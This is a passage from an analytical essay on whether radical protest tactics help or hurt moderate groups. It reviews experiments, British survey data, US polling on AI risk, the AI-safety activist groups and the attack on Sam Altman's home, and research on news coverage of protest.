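| Radical | 3.96 | 4.60 |

When KlimaAlarm endorsed KlimaJetzt, KlimaJetzt's use of radical tactics had almost no effect on KlimaAlarm's support. When KlimaAlarm distanced itself, those tactics raised its support by 0.88 points, or 0.48 standard deviations, more than three times the gain in the American experiments. Distancing had no benefit when KlimaJetzt's tactics were moderate, so people were not just rewarding a group for criticizing a rival. The researchers' analysis suggests that distancing made KlimaAlarm seem less radical, so people identified with it more and, in turn, supported it more. Using radical tactics lowered KlimaJetzt's own support by 1.25 points, more than KlimaAlarm gained.

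The groups' similar names did not prevent the effect. Participants had read a description of each group, which was apparently enough for them to tell the groups apart.

The experiment had no version in which KlimaAlarm kept quiet, so it can't show whether moderates need to condemn radicals or only to avoid endorsing them. The moderates in the American experiments apparently took no position, and they gained 0.14 standard deviations. This is closer to the 0.07 that the Austrian moderates gained when they endorsed the radicals than to the 0.48 they gained when they distanced themselves. Moderates who stay silent may therefore miss most of the benefit, though the countries and samples differ too much for a firm conclusion.

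Every participant also read KlimaAlarm's position. Outside an experiment, millions of people may hear about a blockade while only a few thousand see the moderates' statement about it. The Austrian gain is best read as what condemnation can achieve when people see it.

### The case for staying close

Some researchers think moderates do better by staying close to radicals. Radicals can attract attention but often lack the access to officials needed to turn it into policy, so Climate Matters suggests that radical and moderate groups emphasize the messages they share. Cathy Rogers, a research consultant with Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, gives a British example in Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*. Insulate Britain's blockades of major roads were unpopular, and the group later declared that it had failed. But Social Change Lab credits the blockades with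 making home insulation a far more prominent issue, after which moderate groups working on insulation won policy changes.

Ties to radicals could also help moderates bargain. An official who wants a blockade to end gains little from an agreement with a charity that has no influence over the blockaders. A charity whose leaders have denounced the blockaders on television will find it hard to claim that influence.

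Moderates who condemn radicals might also lose the support of people who admire those radicals. Schwarz and Bless describe an experiment in which a question reminded some Germans that a respected politician's office kept him out of party politics. They then rated his party lower, apparently because they no longer gave it credit for him. A group that disowns popular radicals could lose credit in a similar way, although no one seems to have tested this with protesters.

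In Rogers's account of the Insulate Britain case, the moderates benefited because people were paying attention to insulation. She describes no cooperation between the groups, so the case doesn't show that ties between radicals and moderates are necessary. A moderate group can use that attention by working on the same subject while rejecting the tactics. If the Austrian result holds elsewhere, it probably can't endorse the tactics and still gain much public support. Bargaining is a stronger reason for ties, but it applies only where radicals cause enough disruption for an official to want a deal.

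### The groups that campaign on AI risk

Activist groups concerned with AI risk are mostly young and small, and outsiders could easily confuse them. The table lists four.

| Group | Founded | Main aim | Methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| PauseAI | 2023 | Temporary pause in training the most powerful general AI systems | Lawful protests, petitions, lobbying |
| Stop AI | 2024 | Permanent global ban on superintelligence | Blockades and other nonviolent civil disobedience |
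| ControlAI | 2023 | Political action on extinction risk | Advertising and lobbying, no demonstrations |
| Humans in Control | 2026 | International agreement not to build AI that people can't control | Grassroots campaigning aimed at the 2028 US election |

PauseAI and Stop AI split over tactics. PauseAI requires its protesters to remain nonviolent and obey the law. Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter, who had both been involved in PauseAI, wanted to use civil disobedience. "I kicked them out," Holly Elmore, who heads the separate organization PauseAI US, told Fortune (Goldman, 2026, *Pause AI and Stop AI*). The two men then founded Stop AI. In February 2025, police arrested three of its protesters, including Reichstadter, for blocking the doors of OpenAI's offices. A woman who had locked OpenAI's doors in a Stop AI blockade went to jail in August 2026 (International Business Times UK, 2026,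 *'Regain Your Humanity'*). Others have used similar tactics. The same month, police arrested 13 students who had occupied OpenAI's Washington office (Wilkins, 2026, *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office*).

Stop AI has been openly hostile to the rest of the field. Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI* reports that one of its protesters jumped on stage at a 2025 conference of the effective altruism movement, which funds much of the work on AI safety. The protester called the speaker, who chaired a trust that oversees Anthropic, a murderer. Stop AI has also criticized Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known campaigners against building superintelligence. One of its prominent supporters, Emile Torres, is a leading critic of effective altruism and AI safety. This hostility should help onlookers tell the groups apart, but only if they follow the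 field closely enough to notice it.

Even Stop AI had to disown someone more extreme. In November 2025, OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices after callers told police that one of Stop AI's founders had threatened to kill people there. Stop AI said that he had renounced nonviolence and assaulted another member, and that it had warned the authorities and AI companies about him. It later said that it had removed both founders in 2025. Transformer notes that PauseAI organized a protest with the same man in 2024. PauseAI US responded that it had not worked with Stop AI since Stop AI's founding. The protest came earlier, so both accounts can be true, but a reader who learns of both may not give the dates much weight.

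ControlAI avoids demonstrations. It has persuaded members of both houses of the British Parliament to sign a statement on extinction risk, and once hired a blimp to fly over an AI summit. But the lawful groups do have ties to one another. PauseAI announced that its British branch and ControlAI would jointly host a London launch event for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. PauseAI's largest funder is the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that published an open letter in 2023 calling for a pause in AI development. PauseAI UK reported that an official from the institute took part in a PauseAI conference at the European Parliament.

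These ties matter because audiences disagree about who is radical. *OpenAI locks down San Francisco offices* quotes a Stop AI press release in which an organizer said that PauseAI might seem radical to "AI people and techies" but not to the general public. If he is right, a technology executive may see PauseAI as the radical flank and the Future of Life Institute as the moderate group. Those two have little organizational separation, since one funds the other. The general public may see PauseAI as the moderate group and Stop AI as the radical one, and those two now have almost no organizational ties.

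Similar problems arise inside the PauseAI network. In 2026 PauseAI's international organization publicly withdrew its endorsement from PauseAI US, partly because it objected to attacks on people's character, but PauseAI US kept the shared name. In the comments on *PauseAI has officially disendorsed PauseAI US*, one person wrote that in PauseAI's position they would probably rename their own organization to break the link. Another commenter said big funders were angry at PauseAI in large part because of PauseAI US. If that is right, even donors, who are much better informed than the public, associate the two organizations.

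### How the Altman suspect became linked to PauseAI

Daniel Moreno-Gama, the man accused of the firebombing, had joined PauseAI's public server on Discord, a chat platform, about two years earlier. According to PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026), he posted 34 messages there, none of them an explicit call to violence. Moderators flagged one as ambiguous and warned him. He had no role in the organization and took no part in its campaigns or events. PauseAI banned him after the attack. A moderator began deleting his messages, as is usual after a ban, but stopped once colleagues realized investigators might need them.

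Goldman quotes one of his posts from December 2025: "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." He had also joined Stop AI's public forum. According to the group, he asked there whether speaking about violence would get him banned, and stopped posting after he was told firmly that it would.

Anyone can join PauseAI's server, so joining it shows little about a person's place in the group. But the server is also one of the places where people can volunteer. According to PauseAI, someone from its onboarding team then contacts the new volunteer, arranges a call and asks them to join a team or a local group. Elmore told Goldman that Moreno-Gama did not get any further in this process. People inside the organization can clearly tell a forum user from an active volunteer, but an outsider who sees a suspect's messages under PauseAI's name cannot easily do so.

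The coverage shows how quickly that difference can disappear. On April 12, an update to The Decoder's *Man who firebombed Sam Altman's home* (2026) called the suspect a likely "Pause AI follower" in its headline. A second update that day added the group's denial. Goldman's article three days later carefully explained the split between the two organizations and noted that their names are similar, but its headline introduced "Pause AI and Stop AI" together as "anti-AI groups" facing questions after the attack. A reader who knew neither group and read only the headline would have had little to tell them apart. Transformer had already amended its guide in November 2025 to clarify that not all the groups opposed all forms of AI.

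PauseAI, Stop AI and the Future of Life Institute all condemned the attack. Within hours, Anthony Aguirre, the institute's president, called it "despicable and utterly indefensible" in *FLI CEO’s statement on the attack against Sam Altman’s home* (2026). But Feiner's *The attacks on Sam Altman are a warning for the AI world* reports that Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, wrote that "doomers" should not just condemn the attack but also examine what they had "helped incite". He called the attack the logical outcome of the argument in Yudkowsky and Soares's book. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who has long criticized both protest groups, told Goldman that apocalyptic rhetoric can radicalize anxious young people even without a call to violence.

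Krishnan and Weiss-Blatt object to a belief that radicals and moderates share, so condemning violence does not answer their objection. PauseAI, Stop AI and many lawful campaigners fear the same extinction that the suspect's alleged writings predict. None of them can disown the prediction without giving up the reason for their campaign. The Austrian moderates had an easier task because they had to reject only the radicals' actions.

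One reasonable reply to the critics is that many people believe AI could cause extinction and almost none of them attack anyone, so the belief alone is a poor predictor of violence. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, warned in Goldman's article against conflating groups that want regulation or a pause with those that want to destroy technology by force. PauseAI argues that peaceful groups reduce the danger, because without them desperate people would act alone with nobody to restrain them. The warnings the suspect encountered on both forums may have kept him from discussing violence there, but they did not prevent the attack he is accused of.

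### How much separation there is

PauseAI and Stop AI have different leaders and opposite rules on breaking the law, and they do not work together. The man accused of the attack was less connected to either organization than its volunteers are. The two groups are much less separated ideologically. One demands a temporary pause and the other a permanent ban, but both warn of the same catastrophe. Humans in Control (2026), which is meant to appeal across party lines, makes an international agreement not to build uncontrollable AI its ultimate goal, and many PauseAI supporters could endorse that.

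No poll seems to have asked whether the public can tell these groups apart, and most people have probably heard of none of them. PauseAI reports that it has operated on about $600,000 since 2023 and that its largest protest drew 300 people. The typical onlooker therefore knows neither the radicals nor the moderates and hears of both under a label such as "doomers". Fortune's *Anti-AI sentiment is rising and it's starting to turn violent* (2026) reports that some people online used that word to assign blame after the attack. Elmore expects that people will learn to distinguish the groups as AI becomes a bigger national issue. Until they do, people outside the field probably see little separation between the groups, and a dramatic act by radicals is more likely to make them associate the moderates with the radicals than contrast the two.

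## Prior sympathy with the goal and differences between audiences

People who can tell radicals from moderates may still react to the same protest in opposite ways. One likely reason is that they differ in how much they already sympathize with the movement's goal. For example, three people might read that activists have locked the doors of an AI company. The first already wants AI development to pause. She might have supported some group anyway, and the blockade gives her a reason to choose a lawful one. The second thinks a pause would be a disaster and won't sign even a moderate group's petition for one. The third has thought little about the issue, so the blockade may be most of what he knows about people who want a pause.

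Dasch and colleagues give two reasons to expect the strongest reactions from sympathizers. First, they measured support as willingness to join a group's protests, donate to it or share its posts, which opponents would rarely do whatever tactics the group used. Second, sympathizers are more likely to identify with protesters already, because they share the protesters' opinions, so there is more identification for a radical protest to strengthen or weaken.

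This argument depends on what counts as support. An opponent who will never donate to a moderate group can still vote against the policy it wants, or accept a compromise to end the disruption. Opponents may therefore appear unaffected in a study of donations and protest attendance but affected in a study of policy.

### How opposite reactions can average to zero

Suppose a blockade raises support for a moderate group by 4 points on a 0-to-100 scale among sympathizers, doesn't change it among undecided people, and lowers it by 6 points among opponents. These numbers are invented.

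| Audience | Share of the public | Support before | Support after | Contribution to the average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sympathizers | 30% | 80 | 84 | +1.2 |
| Undecided | 50% | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Opponents | 20% | 20 | 14 | −1.2 |
| Everyone | 100% | 53 | 53 | 0 |

After the blockade, half the public has changed its mind and the gap between sympathizers and opponents has grown from 60 points to 70, but a pollster who reports only the average will find 53 both before and after. Whether this change helps the moderate group depends on whose support it needs. The group is better off if it relies on small donations, since nearly all of them come from sympathizers, but probably worse off if it needs a few hostile legislators to drop their objections.

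### Two experiments and a student replication

Dasch and colleagues ran one experiment in Britain and one in the United States. In the British experiment, 485 people read a made-up newspaper article about a university that planned to serve less environmentally friendly food at its events. In the article, a group called PlanetVeg held a peaceful demonstration and emailed staff and students. Depending on the version, a smaller group called SuperGreens either did much the same or harassed people who wouldn't sign its petition and injured a security guard.

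Support for PlanetVeg, the moderate group, averaged 3.36 on a seven-point scale when SuperGreens was peaceful and 4.12 when it was violent, a gain of half a standard deviation. PlanetVeg's actions were identical in both versions of the story. The gain is more than three times as large as those Simpson and colleagues found. Because SuperGreens hurt someone in the violent version, the result counts against the view that moderates must lose support once radicals turn violent.

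The researchers had planned to test whether sympathizers reacted more, but almost every participant counted as a sympathizer. They measured sympathy by agreement with four general statements, such as that overconsumption threatens life on Earth. Only 6.8 percent of participants scored at or below the midpoint, although almost half the sample was conservative. The scale may have measured a broad attitude that nearly everyone shares rather than support for what the two groups wanted, since a person can agree that overconsumption is dangerous without wanting less meat in a university canteen.

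The 455 participants in the American experiment held a wider range of opinions. They were told about a campaign to ban fracking in Uintah County that had split into two groups over tactics. Green Uintah demonstrated peacefully. In the radical version of the story, the other group, Stop Fracking, rioted, vandalized the mayor's house and destroyed company property. Support for Green Uintah was 3.83 when the other group was violent and 3.56 when it was peaceful, a difference that could be due to chance. The contrast between the groups more clearly hurt Stop Fracking, which participants rated at 2.70 when both groups were violent but at 1.91 when Green Uintah was peaceful.

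The table compares sympathizers, who score one standard deviation above the average on the sympathy scale, with less sympathetic people, who score one standard deviation below it. The last column shows how often chance alone would produce a gap this large between the two audiences.

| Change caused by the contrast between the groups | Sympathizers | Less sympathetic people | Probability of the gap by chance |
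|---|---|---|---|
| Support for the moderates | +0.51 | about 0 | 11% |
| Support for the radicals | −0.88 | −0.45 | 15% |
| Identification with the radicals | −1.06 | −0.42 | 5% |

All three rows fit the prediction that sympathizers react more, but the difference between audiences reaches the usual 5 percent standard only in the last row, and barely. In the first row, the gain for moderates was significant among sympathizers and not among less sympathetic people, but the difference between the two audiences was not significant, so the row does not show that radicals help moderates only among sympathizers.

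The less sympathetic people were also not really opponents, since they scored about 3.4 on a scale from 1 to 7, just below the midpoint. The regression in the paper implies that they rated Stop Fracking at about 1.8 when both groups were violent. The lowest possible rating was 1, so their rating could fall by at most 0.8 points, and it fell by 0.45, more than half of that. Sympathizers' rating started at about 3.4 and fell by 0.88 out of a possible 2.4. Less sympathetic people may seem less sensitive partly because their ratings were already near the bottom of the scale.

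The clearest result on sympathy is that a group's own tactics matter more to people who sympathize with its goal. Sympathizers supported Green Uintah 1.84 points more when it was peaceful beside violent radicals than when both groups were violent. The difference was 0.83 points among less sympathetic people. Because the radicals were violent in both conditions, this comparison is little evidence of how one group's behavior affects support for another.

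*Replication of The Radical Flank* (Kane 2025), a student project at Stanford University, repeated the PlanetVeg experiment with 127 Americans. Support for PlanetVeg was only 0.03 standard deviations higher alongside violent radicals than alongside a peaceful group, with a margin of error of about 0.35. This result is hard to reconcile with the original gain of 0.50 but is consistent with the gain of 0.14 that Simpson and colleagues found. Kane points out that the original sample had more women and more conservatives, and the change of country may also have mattered. Combining Kane's sample with the fracking experiment, weighted by size, gives an average gain for moderates of about 0.12, close to the figure from Simpson and colleagues. For Americans reading a single story, a small gain now looks like a better estimate than a large one.

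Kane's data also slightly strengthen the case that sympathy matters. The moderates' gain rose by 0.29 points for each additional point of sympathy in his sample, and by 0.15 in the fracking experiment. Neither slope is significant alone, but their precision-weighted average is about 0.18, with a margin of error of about 0.16, so it is just distinguishable from zero. In both samples, the effect would change sign at about 3 on the sympathy scale, and radicals would hurt moderates below that point. But few participants were that unsympathetic, and neither study shows a reliable loss among them. These experiments therefore give some evidence that sympathy makes the effect larger, but almost none that low sympathy reverses it. Sympathy was also correlated with age, so it may not be the real cause.

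### Evidence that opponents react more

Some research suggests the opposite. In a 2021 study that Dasch and colleagues summarize, Shuman and colleagues found that nonviolent protest that breaks norms was especially effective at increasing support for a movement's political goals among people who resisted change, but had no such effect on sympathizers. In a 2022 study of the 2020 Black Lives Matter protests, Shuman and colleagues estimated that conservatives would support the protesters' key policy goals more if the protests near them had been partly violent and partly peaceful.

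These findings are compatible with the experiments on sympathizers if disruption affects sympathizers and opponents in different ways. Sympathizers already share the goal, so a blockade can't convert them to it, but it can affect which group they join. People who resist the goal won't join any group, but they may decide that making some concessions is better than facing more disruption. A moderate group would then gain volunteers from sympathizers and concessions from opponents, for unrelated reasons.

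Opponents don't always concede, however. Dasch and colleagues also cite a 2022 study in which Farrer and Klein found that the Green Party won fewer votes near sites of environmental sabotage. They cite a 2019 study by Muñoz and Anduiza as one of several showing that tactics affect audiences differently. In that study, an unexpected riot in Barcelona reduced support for 15-M, Spain's movement against austerity.

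A movement's core supporters have some protection against such a loss because they know many peaceful members. By the reasoning of Schwarz and Bless, this should make it easier for them to treat rioters as exceptions. Someone who mildly approves of the movement but has never met a member has fewer peaceful examples to weigh against the riot. If that is right, the movement is most at risk of losing lukewarm supporters after violence, a group that a simple division into sympathizers and opponents leaves out. In the account of Dasch and colleagues, by contrast, reactions grow steadily with sympathy. Their experiments can't settle the matter because the researchers fitted a straight line across the whole range of opinion, and a straight line can't show a peak in the middle.

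### Just Stop Oil on the M25

*Radical tactics can increase support for more moderate groups*, published in a journal by Ostarek and colleagues in 2024, reports a British survey conducted before and after a Just Stop Oil campaign. From November 7 to 11, 2022, a few activists at a time climbed the gantries above the M25, the motorway around London, and stopped traffic. Social Change Lab, which had learned of the dates in advance, had the polling company YouGov question 1,741 people before the protests began and 1,415 of them again between November 14 and 21. Social Change Lab wrote in Big Issue that the paper's main finding was the same as in the lab's first analysis: awareness of Just Stop Oil made people more likely to support Friends of the Earth.

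The share of people who said they supported Friends of the Earth rose from 50.3 to 52.9 percent. That rise alone is poor evidence of a radical flank effect, because the COP27 climate summit, which could also have raised support, opened on November 6 and ran through most of the survey period. The study had no control group, and one would have been hard to find, since 92 percent of respondents said afterwards that they had heard of Just Stop Oil.

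The researchers instead used differences in how much people's awareness of Just Stop Oil had grown. For each point of awareness a person gained between the two surveys, support for Friends of the Earth rose by an extra 0.09 points on a seven-point scale, and identification with it by an extra 0.14. If the summit had simply made everyone more pro-environment, these changes shouldn't have been correlated. The researchers add that people who followed the summit closely should also have become more supportive of climate policy as their awareness of Just Stop Oil grew, but they did not.

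Even if the whole association is causal, Just Stop Oil would account for only about a third of the rise in average support for Friends of the Earth. Multiplying the 0.21-point rise in average awareness by 0.09 gives an expected increase in support of about 0.02 points, compared with an actual increase of 0.06. The summit or other news would account for the rest.

There are also reasons to doubt the measure of awareness. About 60 percent of respondents said they had heard of a fictional organization that the researchers included as a check. A commenter on the post suspected that some people want to seem well informed about the environment and speak well of Friends of the Earth for the same reason. The comments on *Disruptive climate protests in the UK didn't lead to a loss*, which concerns earlier polling on Just Stop Oil, include a related worry that people who hear about the group are already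 climate-conscious and easier to move in its direction. Comparing each person's answers with their own earlier ones removes fixed differences of this kind, but someone who happened to become interested in the environment that week could still have noticed both groups. The survey also described Just Stop Oil and Friends of the Earth together, which may have sharpened the contrast between them.

The first analysis found signs of polarization on policy. According to *Radical Flank Effect Survey Questions*, the policies included an end to new fossil fuel exploration and a publicly funded home insulation program, and both Just Stop Oil and Friends of the Earth were demanding them. Knowing more about Just Stop Oil went with more support for these policies among people who identified strongly with Friends of the Earth, and with less support among those who identified with it weakly. This pattern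 was statistically strong, but it came from comparing different people, and the researchers agreed with a commenter that it doesn't establish cause. Changes within the same people showed a similar pattern, but one that chance would produce about 14 percent of the time.

Polarization on policy could hurt Friends of the Earth even if opponents did not turn against the organization itself, because the policies were its own. People whose awareness grew did not become more willing to sign a petition, donate or attend an event for the organization. These outcomes are close to those that Dasch and colleagues measured. By contrast, in April 2022, when Just Stop Oil had blockaded oil depots and disrupted the public less, Social Change Lab found that willingness to act had risen and support for climate policy had not fallen.

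Several readers of the study asked what polarization would mean for less popular causes such as animal rights. If radical protest increases support among sympathizers and reduces it among opponents, a movement with few sympathizers should lose support on average. One of the researchers replied that most people have no settled view on such causes, so a radical protest mainly leads them to form one. The evidence doesn't show whether they would come to support or oppose the cause.

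### How many people sympathize with AI-risk activists

By the broadest measure, almost everyone in the United States sympathizes with activists on AI risk. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national survey published on September 30, 91 percent of adults called it very or somewhat important to establish guardrails for AI systems, and 73 percent were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), published eight days later, found that eight in ten wanted the government to prioritize keeping AI under human control. Ortutay and Sanders's *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reports that 64 percent in the same poll said AI was developing too fast and 8 percent too slowly.

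"Guardrails" can mean almost anything from a label on AI-generated pictures to a halt in training. In *New Polling* by AIPI, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, 81 percent of voters in competitive congressional races chose guardrails over no regulation. Agreement tends to be lower when pollsters ask about government regulation. Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* puts it at nearly two-thirds of voters. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact*, 65 percent said the government had done too little to regulate AI.

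Support is lower when poll questions are closer to the activists' demands for a pause, a ban or an international agreement. In May, Fox News (2026) found voters almost evenly divided on whether the United States should work with other countries on AI regulation.

| Position | Share who agree | Poll |
|---|---|---|
| Guardrails for AI are important | 91% | Quinnipiac University Poll |
| AI companies should have to meet independent safety standards, even if this slows development | 86% | Quinnipiac University Poll |
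| AI is developing too fast | 64% | AP-NORC |
| The US should coordinate with other countries | 51% | Fox News |
| US companies should stop developing powerful AI until its safety can be evaluated | 30% | Quinnipiac University Poll |

The last row is closest to what PauseAI wants. It comes from a question with four options, and the largest group, 47 percent, chose to slow down. None of these questions offered the permanent ban that Stop AI demands.

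A survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025) found far more support for a halt, with just under two-thirds of Americans backing an immediate pause in developing advanced AI until it is proved safe. The institute advocates a pause, but the answer options may explain the gap better than bias does. People who are asked only whether they support a pause can say yes to express worry, and many of them would probably choose slower development if it were listed. This explanation is only a guess, because the surveys also took place about a year apart and used different wording.

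The choice of measure could change what a researcher predicts about a blockade. Suppose that, as in the invented example, support for a moderate group rises by 4 points among sympathizers and falls by 6 among opponents. If everyone who wants guardrails counts as a sympathizer and the 7 percent who think them unimportant count as opponents, average support rises by about 3 points. If instead only the 30 percent who want development to stop count as sympathizers, the 47 percent who would slow it down count as undecided, and the remaining 23 percent count as opponents, average support barely changes, falling by about 0.2 points. The second count overstates opposition, since some of the 23 percent may have had no opinion. It is still the better guide, because people who hear about a blockade will also hear the activists' demands, and activists seldom stage blockades to demand guardrails in general.

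Even people who want AI to slow down may have different reasons than the activists do. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 52 percent were more worried about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33 percent were more worried about autonomous AI agents. In the AP-NORC poll, protecting workers ranked about as high as keeping AI under human control. Ortutay and Sanders quote a truck driver in Minnesota whose main concern is losing his job to self-driving trucks. He might well welcome a law that PauseAI supports, but he may not identify with a group that warns of human extinction, and such identification drove support in the experiments.

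People may be more forgiving of radicals when they distrust the company being targeted and are not delayed themselves, although no experiment with AI companies appears to have tested this. In the same Quinnipiac University Poll, 74 percent of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Stop AI blocks OpenAI's doors rather than motorways, so its actions resemble the oil depot blockades more than the M25 protests.

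### How firm the sympathy is

Much of the concern about human survival is mild. Only 38 percent of adults in the Quinnipiac University Poll were very concerned, and a person can be somewhat concerned about a danger they think unlikely. In a poll of 3,008 registered voters conducted between May 29 and June 3, 27 percent thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but most of that 27 percent did not rank AI among their two most important issues (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*).

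On the other hand, 53 percent of Americans in September expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March, according to the Quinnipiac University Poll. The firebombing of Sam Altman's home happened between those two polls. The polls can't isolate its effect, but they suggest that no large or lasting increase in sympathy for AI companies followed.

Polling suggests that politicians could also gain from siding with worried voters. A separate survey of registered voters, Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026), found that 71 percent preferred candidates who support stricter AI guardrails. But respondents give up nothing by saying so, and the question again concerned guardrails. When the Quinnipiac University Poll of adults asked about safety standards that might slow AI development, support remained at 86 percent. Because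 that question included a tradeoff, it is firmer evidence of a wish for regulation than any of the questions without one. A slower pace is still abstract, though, and it would be useful to know how many people would accept losing an AI product they use, or letting China build a more powerful model first.

Party loyalty could weaken agreement of this kind. Worry about AI is common in both parties, and the Annenberg Public Policy Center found that majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans thought the government had regulated too little. But strong worry is more common among Democrats. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53 percent of Democrats, 45 percent of independents and 29 percent of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. Fox News found that six in ten Democrats favored working with other countries, while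 six in ten Republicans preferred that the United States act alone.

Polls differ on whether voters already see AI as one party's issue. Ortutay and Sanders report that few Americans thought either party had an advantage on it. In a Quinnipiac University poll of voters, 42 percent thought Democrats would handle AI better and 29 percent thought Republicans would, but another 29 percent saw no difference or had no opinion. A large part of the electorate therefore does not yet associate the issue with either party.

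Moderate groups that want to slow AI could have an advantage while the issue is not strongly partisan. In Germany, where climate change was already a partisan subject, Mayrhofer and colleagues found that commenters at left-leaning and right-leaning outlets moved in opposite directions. A Republican who wants AI to slow down has, for now, little partisan reason to reject a lawful group that wants the same. If blockades came to be seen as a left-wing tactic, he would have a partisan reason to reject the group, and moderates could lose his support even if their average support held steady.

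## How the news covers radical protest

Few of the people whose opinion of a moderate group might change will see a blockade in person. Most will read about it or watch a clip, after a reporter has chosen what to describe and whom to quote. Two people who are equally sympathetic to a cause may therefore form different impressions of the same protest if they follow different outlets.

### The protest paradigm

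Media researchers use the term "protest paradigm" for the tendency of news coverage to focus on disorder and spectacle rather than on protesters' demands. The idea goes back to Joseph Chan and Chin-Chuan Lee, who in 1984 compared how Hong Kong newspapers with different politics covered protests. Douglas McLeod and James Hertog later described the devices that make up the pattern, drawing partly on news reports of anarchist marches in Minneapolis.

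Reporters can leave little room for protesters' arguments, mainly by treating a protest as a crime, a riot or a carnival. They also rely on police and officials to explain what happened. They often suggest what the public thinks by quoting an annoyed bystander or listing the laws that protesters broke, instead of citing a poll. Some also cast doubt on a group's claims with words such as "so-called", or exaggerate the threat it poses.

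One reporter could write that police arrested three people who kept employees out of an AI company's offices. Another could write that three people blocked the offices to demand outside testing of the company's next model. Both sentences are accurate, but someone who reads only about the arrests has no reason to think about testing.

Reporting routines can produce this kind of coverage even when reporters don't dislike protesters. A police spokesperson can supply the number of arrests within an hour, while checking a claim about extinction takes days and may require an expert. An arrest also happens on a particular day, which makes it easier to report as news than a danger that grows over years. Activists have long planned around such routines. In *Agenda Seeding*, a study of Black-led protests in the 1960s, Wasow (2020) notes that civil rights groups in the South often protested in the morning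 so that film could reach New York in time for the evening news. To one reporter, even an unprecedented picket line in Hattiesburg, Mississippi, was dull, because "blood and guts are news" in such situations.

Extreme tactics do not always attract attention or hostile coverage. An outlet's politics affect its coverage, as Chan and Lee's comparison suggested, and coverage can also change during a long protest. When Irish republican prisoners went on hunger strike in 1981, the British press mostly repeated the government's account but increasingly departed from it, according to Media@LSE (2025). The same article accuses British media of choosing to stay silent about recent hunger strikes by Palestine Action activists.

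### How coverage could help or hurt moderates

News coverage determines which groups people hear about, and then whether they hear about a demand or only an act, and both could affect moderates.

Reporters covering a blockade may ask a moderate group to comment, which presents the group to readers as the reasonable alternative. But they may also give the blockade space that would otherwise have gone to the moderate group's own work. Readers learn about a problem the moderates also work on when a story explains the protesters' demand. If the story covers only what the protesters did, readers have only their conduct to judge, and reporters often describe them with a label, such as "climate activists", that also covers the moderates.

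Suppose, with invented numbers, that each report explaining the demand raises a reader's support for a moderate group by 3 points, and each report covering only the act lowers it by 1. If a share p of the reports explain the demand, the average change per report is:

3p − (1 − p) = 4p − 1

This is zero when p is one quarter, however many reports there are. On these assumptions, more reports make the total gain or loss larger, but whether it is a gain or a loss depends on what the reports are about. Real effects are unlikely to grow in proportion to coverage, since the tenth report on the same blockade probably changes few minds.

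There is reasonable evidence that protest attracts attention. *Protests spark media attention about climate change* draws on more than 90,000 climate articles that nine large German outlets published between 1990 and 2021. It also uses data on other events that could prompt coverage, such as heat waves and UN climate summits, to separate their influence from that of protests. Climate Matters reports that disruptive climate protests in Germany drew much more engagement on X than conventional ones. They also polarized users more, and the users who spread insulting descriptions of the protesters were mainly right-wing.

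A protest can get more attention without people learning what it is about. In a talk, Helena Rauxloh, who studies coverage of climate protests, gave the example of Just Stop Oil's defacing of Stonehenge in 2024. Many headlines about such protests did not identify the cause, according to notes on the talk in Snurb (2024), a media research blog.

### Rights and riots in the 1960s

Wasow examined both steps with data from the United States between 1960 and 1972. He theorizes that violence of any kind attracts reporters, but that the protesters' own conduct determines what the reporters write about. The table shows the theory's predictions.

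| Who uses violence | Amount of coverage | Main subject |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Low | Rights |
| Police or vigilantes only | High | Rights |
| Protesters only | High | Riots and disorder |
| Both sides | High | Riots and disorder |

To test it, he first collected 274,950 front-page headlines from seven newspapers. An increase in nonviolent protest predicted more headlines and speeches in Congress about civil rights the next day, while an increase in violent protest predicted more about riots. He also ran 18 tests of the opposite pairings, such as whether violent protest predicted news about civil rights, and found no significant link in 17 of them. Violent protest therefore seems to have added coverage of riots without reducing coverage of civil rights, at least from one day to the next.

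Wasow then randomly sampled 500 protests and found 3,213 newspaper articles about them. The word "march" was about two and a half times as common in articles about nonviolent protests, and "shot" was about three times as common where protesters had used violence. When only the police were violent, articles still used the language of rights. In a separate analysis of the New York Times, violence by protesters was associated with more articles, longer articles and placement nearer the front page, even after he accounted for police violence.

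These word counts show that reporters wrote about violence when it occurred. They are not evidence of bias, because an article about a shooting has to use the word "shot". The coverage of peaceful protests suggests that, without the violence, reporters would often have explained the protesters' demands.

The 1962 campaign against segregation in Albany, Georgia, shows how a few people's violence can represent a whole movement in the news. The campaign was mostly nonviolent, and the police chief, Laurie Pritchett, restrained his officers. After some people threw bricks and bottles at police in July, the New York Times ran a front-page story about an angry crowd of 2,000. Martin Luther King and other leaders called off further protests and declared a day of penance, in effect distancing themselves from violence they had neither planned nor approved.

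Wasow also estimated how protests changed the Democratic share of the presidential vote in mostly white counties. He used several methods because unrest does not happen at random, so counties near a riot might have been turning Republican anyway.

| Comparison | Type of protest | Change in Democratic vote share, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| The same counties over time, 1964–72 | Nonviolent | +1.6 |
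| The same counties over time, 1964–72 | Violent | −2.2 to −5.4 |
| Counties near and far from violent protests in April 1968 | Violent | −1.6 to −1.8 |
| Counties with more and less rain after King's assassination | Violent | −5.6 to −7.9 |

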